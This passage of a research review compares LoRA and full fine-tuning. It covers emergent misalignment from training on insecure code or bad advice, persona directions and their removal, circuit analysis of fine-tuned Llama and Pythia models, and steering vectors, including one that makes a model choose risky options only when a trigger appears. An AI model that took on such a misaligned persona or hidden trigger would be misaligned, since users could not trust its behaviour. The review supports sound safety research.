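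The fully fine-tuned models also answered most of the questions with code, which left few prose answers that could be misaligned. Across the first three seeds of the instruct model, about 12 of 360 coherent prose answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning (3.4%), compared with about 123 of 1,820 after LoRA (6.8%). When only coherent prose answers are counted, LoRA's rate is twice as high instead of ten times as high.

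The few prose answers from a model that mostly writes code may not be typical. To get more of them, Drake and Eberstadt prompted a fully fine-tuned version of the coding model to reason step by step. About 90% of its answers were then prose, and at most 1.8% of the coherent answers were misaligned. This suggests that the model would not have shown a high rate of misalignment if it had answered in prose more often, but they did not test LoRA this way.

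It is also unclear whether full fine-tuning taught the model to write insecure code as well as LoRA did. In separate experiments on the instruct model, 26% to 28% of coherent code was insecure after LoRA and 17% to 23% after full fine-tuning, compared with about 14% after full fine-tuning on secure code. The experiments may have used different coding prompts, but their results are no evidence that full fine-tuning taught the task better.

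### Two ways to build a persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt built their main persona direction from LoRA models that had become misaligned. They averaged the residual stream over misaligned answers, did the same for aligned answers, and subtracted:

p = average state on misaligned answers − average state on aligned answers

They used layers 49 to 53, near the end of the network, where this direction best separated models trained on insecure code from those trained on secure code. We call p the fine-tune direction.

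Using the fine-tune direction to compare methods is somewhat circular, because it comes from the answers of LoRA models, which may score higher on it for that reason alone. Drake and Eberstadt therefore built a second direction without any fine-tuned model. They gave the original instruct model pairs of system prompts, one asking for an evil character and one for an ethical character, and took the difference between its average states on the two sets of answers. The cosine between this prompt direction and the fine-tune direction was 0.35 to 0.55, depending on the seed of the LoRA models.

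To measure movement, they fed the same set of answers to a model before and after fine-tuning. The score is the cosine between p and the average change in the hidden state. A positive score means fine-tuning moved the hidden states toward those typical of misaligned answers. This model's hidden states have 5,120 entries, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.014 in absolute value.

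They first computed the score on the answers that had defined the fine-tune direction, then on 200 answers from the original instruct model to 20 other questions. The table shows the scores for both sets of answers for one seed.

| Model and training data | Answers | Persona direction | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, insecure code | First set | Fine-tune | +0.11 | −0.10 |
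| Instruct, secure code | First set | Fine-tune | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Base, insecure code | First set | Fine-tune | +0.15 | −0.07 |
| Base, secure code | First set | Fine-tune | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Instruct, insecure code | Second set | Fine-tune | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Base, insecure code | Second set | Fine-tune | +0.12 | −0.18 |
| Instruct, insecure code | Second set | Prompt | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| Base, insecure code | Second set | Prompt | +0.11 | −0.12 |

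LoRA scores higher than full fine-tuning in every row with insecure code, for every set of answers and every direction, but the signs are less reliable. For the instruct model, LoRA's movement along the persona axis is positive on the first set of answers and slightly negative on the second, so the two methods don't always push this model in opposite directions.

Full fine-tuning's negative movement also depends little on whether the training code is insecure. Over four seeds of the instruct model, it averaged −0.073 after insecure code and −0.065 after secure code, a difference well within the spread between seeds. The method, or perhaps its high learning rate, caused the movement.

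### How much of the change lies along the direction

A cosine of 0.11 means that only about 1% of the squared length of the change lies along the persona direction. A much larger part lies along the difference between the instruct and base versions of the model, which Drake and Eberstadt also measured. All four kinds of fine-tuned instruct model (LoRA or full, secure or insecure) moved toward the base version, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80. This may be because they were all trained on a plain template without the usual chat markers.

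These figures limit how different the LoRA and full fine-tuning changes can have been overall. If two changes have cosines of −0.75 and −0.80 with the same axis, their cosine with each other must be between about 0.2 and nearly 1, and it is about 0.6 if they are otherwise unrelated. However, training on insecure code moved the base model toward the instruct version with LoRA (+0.24) and away from it with full fine-tuning (−0.34).

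Movement along a persona direction does not reliably predict behavior, either. The LoRA instruct model with seed 4 moved 6.6 units along the fine-tune direction, close to the five-seed average of 7.9, but gave almost no misaligned answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) urge similar caution about abrupt transitions in LoRA's weights, which earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment. They reproduced the misalignment with LoRA, but the transitions did not consistently accompany misbehavior.

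Drake and Eberstadt looked for the persona direction in the weight updates as well. For a matrix that writes into a residual stream with d entries, and with p scaled to length 1, their measure is

enrichment = ‖pᵀΔW‖² / (‖ΔW‖² / d)

The numerator is the part of the update that writes along p, and the denominator is the amount expected for a random direction. In the instruct model, enrichment was 3.7 for LoRA on insecure code, 1.7 for LoRA on secure code, and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either. LoRA therefore wrote more strongly along p than chance would predict, but with d = 5,120, even 3.7 times chance is less than 0.1% of the squared size of the update.

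For the prompt direction, by contrast, enrichment was only between 1.04 and 1.49 for every method and dataset, although Drake and Eberstadt had predicted a high value for LoRA on insecure code. The concentration in LoRA's weights is thus specific to a direction that came from LoRA models.

### Predictions that held and predictions that failed

Drake and Eberstadt wrote down their predictions before running several tests that they added in a revision. About half of the predictions were at least partly wrong.

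| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The two persona directions overlap more than an unrelated control | Held, but the overlap was modest |
| Along the prompt direction, LoRA on insecure code moves up, LoRA on secure code stays near zero, and full fine-tuning moves down | Held for the base model; for the instruct model, the order held but the signs did not |
| LoRA's weight update is enriched along the prompt direction | Failed |
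| Adding the prompt direction causes more misalignment than a random direction | Held in all six tests |
| Removing the prompt direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduces misalignment | Not supported; the rate was 27.3%, compared with 21.0% before |
| Rank-1 LoRA causes more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate | Held at two rates, failed at the lowest |
| With LoRA, bad medical advice causes more misalignment than good advice | Held |
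| Directions built only from the training texts of the advice datasets cause misalignment | Failed |

The causal result is the strongest one here. Adding the prompt direction to the original instruct model raised its misalignment rate from zero to 11.5%, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at zero. The prompt direction can therefore produce misaligned answers, but this doesn't show that LoRA models rely on it. The failed enrichment test counts against the idea that LoRA mainly writes along it.

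### Transplanting, inverting and preventing

Drake and Eberstadt tested transplanting, which means taking the fine-tune direction from one model and adding it to the residual stream of another that shares only its pretraining. For example, they added the direction from a misaligned instruct model to the base model. Over three seeds, transplants gave 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They left out seed 4 because its model had produced only one misaligned prose answer, too few to define a direction.

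They also tried to restore misalignment by adding the fine-tune direction to an instruct model fully fine-tuned on insecure code, but the misalignment rate stayed at or below 0.25%. The original instruct model did not respond to the direction either, so this result does not show that full fine-tuning had disabled the direction.

The inversion is a rise in misalignment when steering away from it would be expected to lower it. During full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of that model's persona direction from the residual stream, then removed this offset before testing. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-weight model, averaged over three seeds, and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight model. Subtracting random directions of the same length lowered the rates.

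A simple explanation is that the model learned to compensate for the offset during training. If the offset always lowers the residual stream by 2 units along some direction, the model can learn to add 2 units back, which leaves the residual stream 2 units too high once the offset is removed. Drake and Eberstadt propose much the same explanation but have not tested it separately.

They did not find that steering full fine-tuning toward the persona direction caused misalignment. With insecure code, the steered runs gave 12 misaligned answers out of 2,400, the same number as the unsteered runs. This is unsurprising under the offset explanation, because steering already supplies the direction during training, so the model does not have to learn to produce it.

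Two changes to training reduced misalignment in LoRA models trained on insecure code. The first added a prompt during training that described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, and misalignment fell from about 5% to zero in all three seeds. The second removed the fine-tune direction from the residual stream at every training step, but not during testing. Among coherent prose answers, 0.8% to 2.0% were then misaligned, compared with 5.1% to 10.0% after removing a random direction instead.

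### Removing a persona subspace throughout training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried a similar intervention on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, again with LoRA only, but used up to four directions at each of three layers instead of a single direction. To find these directions, Nadaf ran the original model on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answers were the same, differences in the hidden states reflected the described writer, not the content. Nadaf fixed the directions before training any misaligned model.

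With the directions as the columns of an orthonormal matrix Q, the intervention replaces each hidden state h at those layers with

h − QQᵀh

This removes the part of h that lies in the persona subspace. Nadaf applied it on every forward pass while training the model on risky financial advice, then tested the model without the removal.

| Intervention during LoRA training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
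| None | 27.7% |
| Remove the persona subspace from the hidden states | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same rank | 27.5% |
| None, with only two kinds of matrix trained | 26.7% |
| Remove the persona subspace from those matrices' gradients | 26.6% |

Adding a persona direction to the original model, before any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while nearly all answers stayed coherent. Adding random directions at the same strengths produced no misaligned answers. So the subspace can cause misalignment, and LoRA did not produce misalignment when the subspace was unavailable.

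The zero is hard to interpret because the model also stopped giving reckless financial advice, which it had done in 90% of relevant answers without the intervention. It may therefore have been unable to learn the narrow behavior at all, in which case the experiment doesn't isolate a route from that behavior to broad misalignment. Nadaf notes that the two measures aren't independent, since both come from the same alignment score. The random subspace was also a limited control because, although it had the same rank as the persona subspace, it probably carried much less of the model's activity.

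Filtering the gradients prevented the trained matrices from writing directly into the persona subspace, but the model became just as misaligned. Perhaps an early layer learns to write along another direction, which a later frozen layer turns into a persona direction. Removing the persona subspace from the hidden states blocks that path, but filtering the gradients does not. Two weight updates could therefore have the same effect on the persona direction even if they have nothing in common along it. Likewise, full fine-tuning's low enrichment does not by itself rule out an effect on the persona direction.

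Removing the subspace also had less effect once misalignment had formed. When Nadaf removed it at test time, the misalignment rate fell by only 36%, from 27.9% to 17.7%. Some of the behavior may depend on other directions, or removal at test time may be a weaker intervention.

### The reported replication under full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt's experiments don't support the claim that removing persona directions during training works for full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. Nadaf implies that it does by writing that they removed these directions at two other model sizes under a different fine-tuning method, and that misalignment fell in both cases.

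Nadaf's appendix identifies the two results, both from the 32-billion-weight model. The misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to 1.6% when Drake and Eberstadt removed the fine-tune direction during training, the same kind of intervention as Nadaf's but with LoRA. The rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8% in a fully fine-tuned model, but there they removed the direction only after training, while the model was answering questions.

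The first result therefore replicates Nadaf's training-time intervention in a larger model with the same fine-tuning method. The second extends the weaker test-time intervention to full fine-tuning, where it removed about 54% of the misalignment. Neither paper removes a persona direction during full fine-tuning. In the closest experiment, subtracting a fixed amount of the direction made misalignment worse. But subtraction shifts the hidden states by the same amount each time, while projection sets their component along the direction to zero.

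### A shortcut for LoRA and a dedicated solution for full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt explain their results by saying that low-rank LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses an existing persona that happens to write bad code. In their view, full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately.

Several measurements fit this account. At the start of training, moving the hidden states toward the persona direction lowered the loss on insecure code more than on secure code. After full fine-tuning, the same shift hardly affected the loss. The fully fine-tuned model also never went through a misaligned phase. At most 0.75% of its answers were misaligned at any of eight checkpoints.

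They also checked whether the full update contained a LoRA-like change that its other components masked. They kept only the strongest R singular components of the update and measured the movement along the fine-tune direction. It was −0.12 with one component and −0.08 with 32, compared with +0.14 for the rank-32 LoRA model. So the strongest part of the full update did not reproduce LoRA's change, at least along this direction.

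The evidence on capacity itself is less convincing. In a single-seed test at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, as the account predicts. But at 3 × 10⁻⁶, it rose from zero at rank 1, where the model had learned nothing, to 5.1% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt therefore describe this as a joint effect of rank and learning rate. In the main runs, the fully fine-tuned model also fitted the training data less well than LoRA did. One might have expected a lower loss if more capacity had made a separate solution easier to learn.

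### Similar misalignment from bad medical advice

LoRA and full fine-tuning produce more similar behavior when the training data is bad medical advice than when it is insecure code. With the medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt found 25.1% misaligned answers after LoRA and 22.1% after full fine-tuning of the instruct model. For the base model, the rates were 28.5% and 21.3%. Each figure comes from one seed.

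In the fully fine-tuned instruct model, removing the model's own persona direction cut misalignment roughly in half, but removing the direction found in the LoRA models trained on insecure code did not reduce it. So misalignment after full fine-tuning did not depend on the direction that accompanied it after LoRA. But the models were also trained on different data, so this doesn't show that the training method caused the difference.

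Comparisons between persona directions have the same limitation. Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the residual stream to discount directions in which all hidden states vary strongly, then computed cosines between the persona directions. The directions from LoRA on insecure code and full fine-tuning on medical advice had a cosine of 0.27, while those from different seeds of LoRA on insecure code reached 0.75 to 0.84. However, the directions from full fine-tuning on financial advice and full fine-tuning on sports advice had a cosine of only 0.04, so different data can produce dissimilar directions even when the method is the same.

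Nadaf reports much more agreement between LoRA models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. The changes in their hidden states had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. These results aren't directly comparable with Drake and Eberstadt's, because Nadaf compared the overall changes that fine-tuning caused, while Drake and Eberstadt compared the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. They therefore don't establish that LoRA leads different datasets to one solution and full fine-tuning to several. The measured similarity also depends on scale, since the rescaling lowered the cosine for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04.

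### A search for other solutions

If training can reach several solutions, in some of them the model might learn the narrow behavior without becoming broadly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find such a solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with LoRA. Some runs lowered the learning rate gradually, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles, which might move training from one minimum to another.

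They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large gap in alignment would suggest that the better-aligned run had found a different, safer solution. The largest gap shrank steadily as they sampled more answers, as expected if it were mostly noise. No run had clearly better alignment than another at an equal or lower loss.

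Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may have reached one minimum or several that all cause misalignment. Their scores cannot distinguish the two, and for this experiment they did not report loss barriers or compare the runs' weight updates. They also searched only with LoRA. In Drake and Eberstadt's runs, full fine-tuning on the same kind of financial advice still gave 13.9% misaligned answers, so switching methods does not reliably avoid misalignment either.

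### One route or several

When models were trained on insecure code, the training method affected both what they learned to do and how their hidden states changed. This is good evidence that LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach different solutions from the same data, although the learning rates may explain part of the difference. It is not evidence that the two methods produce the same behavior through different internal changes, because the fully fine-tuned models mostly did not show emergent misalignment.

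The interventions suggest that persona directions are one cause of misalignment under both methods, though the directions may differ between methods. Removing such directions from already misaligned models left about half of the misalignment after full fine-tuning and almost two thirds after LoRA, so other directions may also contribute. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines the separate question of whether misaligned models share attention heads.

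Fine-tuning models on bad medical advice would be a practical way to test whether LoRA and full fine-tuning cause misalignment through the same internal change. Researchers could train several seeds with each method, tune each method's learning rate separately, and keep models with about equal misalignment rates. They could then extract a persona direction from each model and remove it from all the others. If a LoRA model's direction reduced misalignment in fully fine-tuned models as much as it did in other LoRA models, the two methods would share at least that part of the mechanism. If directions transferred well between seeds of the same method but not between methods, the methods would have reached similar behavior through different internal changes.

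## The attention heads and connections that carry a learned task

A persona direction describes what a model adds to its residual stream, but not which components add it. Researchers can look for those components in models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning and check whether they match. In the most direct comparison so far, two versions of Llama-7B were trained on the same arithmetic data, one with each method. The attention heads that performed a task in one model were almost enough to perform it in the other. But shared heads don't prove a shared mechanism, because one head can contribute to many tasks and different sets of heads can perform the same task.

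### How researchers find and test a circuit

A circuit is the part of a model that carries out a task. Researchers describe it as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects two nodes when the later one reads the earlier one's output from the residual stream.

To find a circuit, researchers run the model on a prompt it answers correctly and replace some of its internal values with those from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the answer. They replace the output of one node at a time, or only the part of that output that travels along one edge. If the correct answer becomes much less likely, that node or edge belongs in the circuit.

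They then test the circuit by disabling everything outside it, for example by fixing each excluded head at its average output. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance survives:

faithfulness = F(circuit) / F(full model)

Here F is accuracy or another measure of performance. If the full model answers 80% of questions correctly and the circuit alone answers 72%, faithfulness is 0.9. A high score means the circuit is sufficient for the task, but the model may not need it, because other components may be able to take over when it fails.

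### Entity tracking in four versions of Llama-7B

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. Given "The key is in Box B, the cup is in Box T. Box T contains the", the model should continue with "cup". The actual prompts had seven boxes, so picking an object at random would be right 14% of the time.

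The study compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations, Goat on arithmetic problems with LoRA, and FLoat on the same arithmetic problems with full fine-tuning. Goat and FLoat both tracked objects correctly in 82% of cases, up from 66% for Llama-7B, even though they were fine-tuned only on arithmetic.

To find Llama-7B's circuit, Prakash and colleagues first identified the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The circuit has 72 heads in four groups, counting a head once for each group it belongs to. One group appears to read the part of the prompt that first mentions the box. The next determines the position of the correct object, another passes this position to the last token, and the final group uses it to find and copy the object.

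They checked these roles by patching between prompts with different boxes and objects. Suppose the correct object is second in prompt A and third in prompt B. If heads carry the object's position, copying their outputs from prompt B into prompt A should make the model name prompt A's third object. The position heads had this effect in all four models.

Prakash and colleagues then repeated the search in Goat and FLoat and found a circuit of 175 heads in each. The table shows each model's accuracy with all its heads active and with only the heads of one circuit active.

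| Model | All heads | Llama-7B's circuit | Goat's circuit | FLoat's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% | 69% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 76% | 70% |
| Goat (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| FLoat (full) | 82% | 72% | 79% | 82% |

The original circuit had a faithfulness of 1.00 in Llama-7B, 0.97 in Vicuna, 0.89 in Goat and 0.88 in FLoat. Random sets with the same number of heads scored close to zero. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserved and strengthened the existing mechanism and added components to it.

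It is less clear that fine-tuning added the extra heads. The search ranks heads but gives no natural cutoff. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for each of the other two, then removed those that contributed little, so part of the difference in size comes from this choice. Goat's larger circuit also works better in Llama-7B than Llama-7B's own circuit does. Many of the extra heads may therefore have been useful before fine-tuning. (The 77% even exceeds the full model's score, probably because some of the excluded heads work against the right answer.)

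### Goat and FLoat compared directly

Goat's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 in FLoat, and FLoat's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 in Goat. Each fine-tuned model can therefore do the task almost as well using only the heads in the other's circuit as it can using all of its own heads.

In the published lists of heads, the two circuits have 175 entries each and share 113 (the same head in the same group), whereas two random selections would share about eight. Each circuit contains 54 of the 72 entries in Llama-7B's circuit, so Prakash and colleagues' term "superset" is only roughly right. Of the other 121 entries in each circuit, 69 are shared. The LoRA and full fine-tuning circuits therefore overlap substantially even in heads that were not in the original circuit.

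The corresponding groups also have the same roles in both models. To find out where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of one group at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B while both models read the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the group that fetches the object raised Llama-7B's performance to that of the fine-tuned model, for both Goat and FLoat. Copying those of the group that passes on the position also helped considerably. But a head's output depends on what earlier layers computed, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the weights of those heads.

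The position heads of the original circuit became more accurate in FLoat but stayed about as accurate in Goat as in Llama-7B. When Prakash and colleagues disabled the circuit's whole group of heads that fetch the object, Goat still answered 41% of questions correctly and FLoat 51%. When only the circuit was active, disabling the same heads left accuracy at 21% in Goat and 8% in FLoat. Heads outside the circuit can therefore do part of the fetching, apparently more of it in FLoat.

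With one model per method, such differences could be ordinary variation between training runs. The 113 shared entries also have no baseline from a second Goat or FLoat trained with a different seed. The tests left every MLP active, so they could not detect a difference between the methods in how the MLPs process information. They also kept all connections between the selected heads, so they show that the same heads are sufficient, not that those heads pass information to each other along the same edges.

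Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs only between Llama-7B and each fine-tuned model. Copying them between Goat and FLoat, in both directions, would compare the methods more closely.

### Edges that change during arithmetic training

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the connections between model components (edges) in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They trained Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic tasks it initially did poorly on. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 200, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 90.3% with rank-32 LoRA and to 90.5% with full fine-tuning, so the two methods produced nearly the same behavior.

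Wang and colleagues used a method called EAP-IG to find circuits. It estimates the effect of corrupting an edge from gradients instead of testing each edge separately:

edge score ≈ |(e_corrupted − e_clean) · average gradient|

Here e is the activation passed along the edge, and the gradient measures how much a small change in e affects the loss. The average covers five points between the clean and corrupted activations. Wang and colleagues kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores.

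They repeated this at several checkpoints during training and calculated a change rate. For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, they divided the number of edges that had changed by the number of edges in the first circuit, then averaged the results. They did the same for nodes. Under LoRA, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, AdaLoRA and IA3 (which trains only vectors that rescale activations). IA3 changed both edges and nodes less than LoRA and AdaLoRA did, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the fact that it trains fewer parameters.

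Circuits changed less as training went on, and the trends were very similar for full fine-tuning and LoRA. But these comparisons measure only how much the circuits changed, so they don't show whether the two methods arrived at the same circuit. For example, if a circuit has edges a, b, c and d, LoRA could replace a with e while full fine-tuning replaces b with f. The change rates would be identical, but the final circuits would share only c and d. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the final LoRA and full fine-tuning circuits overlap.

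Edges also change more than nodes partly because of how nodes are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. Pythia-1.4B has some 400 heads and MLPs and about 80,000 possible edges between them. A circuit with 5% of the edges therefore has about ten per node, and a head could lose most of them and still count as unchanged.

Some of the edge changes may also be noise. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly extracted circuits from Pythia models without fine-tuning them. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For a simple copying task in Pythia-1.4B, circuits from fresh samples of the same kind of prompt had an average overlap of only 0.39. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the average was 0.80. Makou and colleagues used a different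 search method, so these figures don't apply exactly here, but they show why a comparison of two training methods needs a baseline from repeated searches.

Wang and colleagues also used their results to improve LoRA, by giving a higher rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most in an earlier fine-tuning run. With numbers up to 300, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. This suggests that the edge changes indicate something about where the model learns the task. However, the selected layers also had a higher learning rate than the rest of the model, which may account for some of the gain.

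### Strengthening an old circuit or building a new one

Wang and colleagues say fine-tuning forms new circuits, but Prakash and colleagues found that it mostly strengthens an existing one. The results conflict less than the conclusions, because Prakash and colleagues compared heads while Wang and colleagues emphasize edges. The nodes in the arithmetic circuits remained largely the same.

How well a model did the task before fine-tuning also matters. Llama-7B could already track objects fairly well, so fine-tuning had a working mechanism to strengthen. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B got three quarters of the arithmetic problems with numbers up to 200 wrong. Its circuits were already more than 70% faithful, but faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the full model's performance, even when that performance is poor. The original arithmetic circuit may therefore describe how the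 model got problems wrong.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, make a similar point about methods that locate the parameters responsible for a task and then train only those. They argue that, for an entirely new task, the neurons that look important before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that matter afterwards. They use a very short trial run to estimate which neurons will matter after fine-tuning, and report that this guides fine-tuning better than measurements on the model before fine-tuning.

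How much of a circuit remains after fine-tuning may therefore depend more on what the model could already do than on the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Neither study tested this, because neither applied both methods to a familiar and an unfamiliar task in the same model.

### Three misaligned models with shared heads

Another way to judge how much the fine-tuning method matters is to keep it fixed and change the data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* does this by comparing three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

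For each model, the researchers calculated a misalignment direction in the residual stream from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the hidden state along that direction at layer 23. Of the 368 heads tested, three ranked in the top five by this measure in all three models. If five heads were picked at random for each model, the three sets would have even one head in common less than once in a thousand attempts.

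They next replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each model with those the original model would have produced. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

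Restoring the selected heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models, without making answers less coherent. In the medical model, it removed about two fifths, and restoring random heads also had some effect. These rates come from nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so they may not hold for other prompts.

To test whether the three shared heads do the same work, the researchers exchanged their outputs between models. They measured how much more likely each model found a fixed misaligned answer than an aligned one, using average log-probability per token, and calculated

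recovery = (donor's heads − original heads) / (own heads − original heads)

where each term is the model's preference with those heads in place. The financial model's preference was 0.013 with its own heads and −0.107 with those of the original model. With the medical model's heads it was −0.037, a recovery of about 0.6. Across the six pairings, average recovery ranged from 0.59 to 1.19. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least in their effect on these fixed answers. The exchange did not test whether they are interchangeable when the models write their own answers.

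This experiment offers a possible baseline for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, though it can't show whether full fine-tuning would use the same heads. If models trained with LoRA on three different datasets use similar heads, then finding different heads after full fine-tuning on one of those datasets would be stronger evidence that the training method affects which heads a model uses.

However, two features of the design may make the three models look more alike than they are. The same answer pairs, all written by the medical model, defined the misalignment direction in every model. The three runs also used the same seed, so they may have started from the same random A matrices, which can make LoRA updates similar regardless of what the models learn. Repeating the runs with different seeds would show how much of the agreement remains.

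### Shared location and shared function

A large overlap in components can mean little, because unrelated tasks also share many components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from five language models. The circuits of heads and MLPs that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs, which probably do general work that almost any task needs.

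Overlap between circuits also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and another method to find circuits for the same task, and the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped more than that.

Circuits made of smaller units are more specific to a task but less stable. When Li and Subramani used individual MLP neurons, disabling a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than disabling another task's, depending on the search method. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for a single example. LoRA's parameters show a similar pattern. In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), the adapter parameters with the highest gradient scores depended on the random initialization of LoRA's A matrix, while the layers and types of matrix that contained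 them stayed the same across seeds. Two training methods could therefore match in which layers or heads they use and still differ at a finer level.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that, in fully fine-tuned models, the layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not those with the most important connections. LoRA and full fine-tuning could therefore change a model in the same places but rely on different components for the task, or change it in different places but rely on the same components.

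The same study found that for dissimilar tasks, such as sentiment classification and translation, the more their important components overlapped, the more training on one tended to lower performance on the other. Freezing the shared components and training only the rest of the model recovered part of the lost performance. The two tasks evidently relied on the same components but required them to work differently.

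Different circuits can also perform the same task. Makou and colleagues searched for copying circuits separately with common and rare words, and found different edges for each. Yet the edges found only for one group of words improved copying of the other groups 81% to 97% as much. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search had found different parts of one mechanism.

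They also found that testing whole components can hide such differences between circuits. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Prakash and colleagues kept whole heads when they tested Goat and FLoat, so the edges between those heads could still differ despite the high faithfulness scores.

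Overlap alone does not predict whether a circuit will work elsewhere. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different versions of an entity-binding task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two of them had an overlap of 0.46. The first reached 96% faithfulness on the second's prompts, but the second reached only 39% on the first's prompts, where the first reached 93%. Goat's and FLoat's circuits have nearly the same overlap, 0.48 when counted by heads, and each worked well in the other model. Those transfer tests are therefore better evidence than the number of shared heads that LoRA and full fine-tuning strengthened a similar mechanism.

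## Behaviors that a single added vector can reproduce

Different fine-tuning methods should be most likely to make the same internal change when a behavior needs only a simple one. The simplest is to add the same vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream for every input. Researchers have found that steering vectors can reproduce much of what fine-tuning teaches, including a preference for risk and clearer lettering in generated images. But quite different vectors can often produce the same behavior, so finding one that works doesn't show that every fine-tuned model uses it.

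### Out-of-context reasoning

In out-of-context reasoning, a model combines facts scattered through its fine-tuning data to answer questions that don't appear in that data. For example, a model trained on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities may then be able to identify the city. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied several such tasks in Gemma 3 12B. In one, they trained the model to always choose the risky option in invented scenarios, then tested whether it would describe itself as risk-seeking. In another, they trained it on inputs and outputs of a function, such as 3x + 2, that was identified only by a code name, then asked it to describe the function.

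Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA on one MLP matrix in a single layer. On the risk, function and city tasks, this worked as well as adapting every layer, or better. They then collected the vectors ΔWx that the adapter added for 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter could have used 64 directions but used little more than one. (The absolute value hides the sign, so the adapter may still have pushed some tokens one way along this line and other tokens the opposite way.)

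A fixed vector extracted from the adapter could partly replace it. On the function task, such vectors matched LoRA in early layers, though their results varied more and they generalized less well. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks. But Wang and colleagues chose to add these vectors at the code name in the function and city tasks, and at the last token before the answer in the risk task. By choosing the positions, they supplied some of the selectivity that LoRA has to learn.

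The effect of a constant vector can also depend on the input. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They added this vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changes the last token's attention queries so that its heads pick up information from the trigger when it is present. The behavior disappeared when Wang and colleagues restored the original query vectors at that token.

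### Subliminal learning

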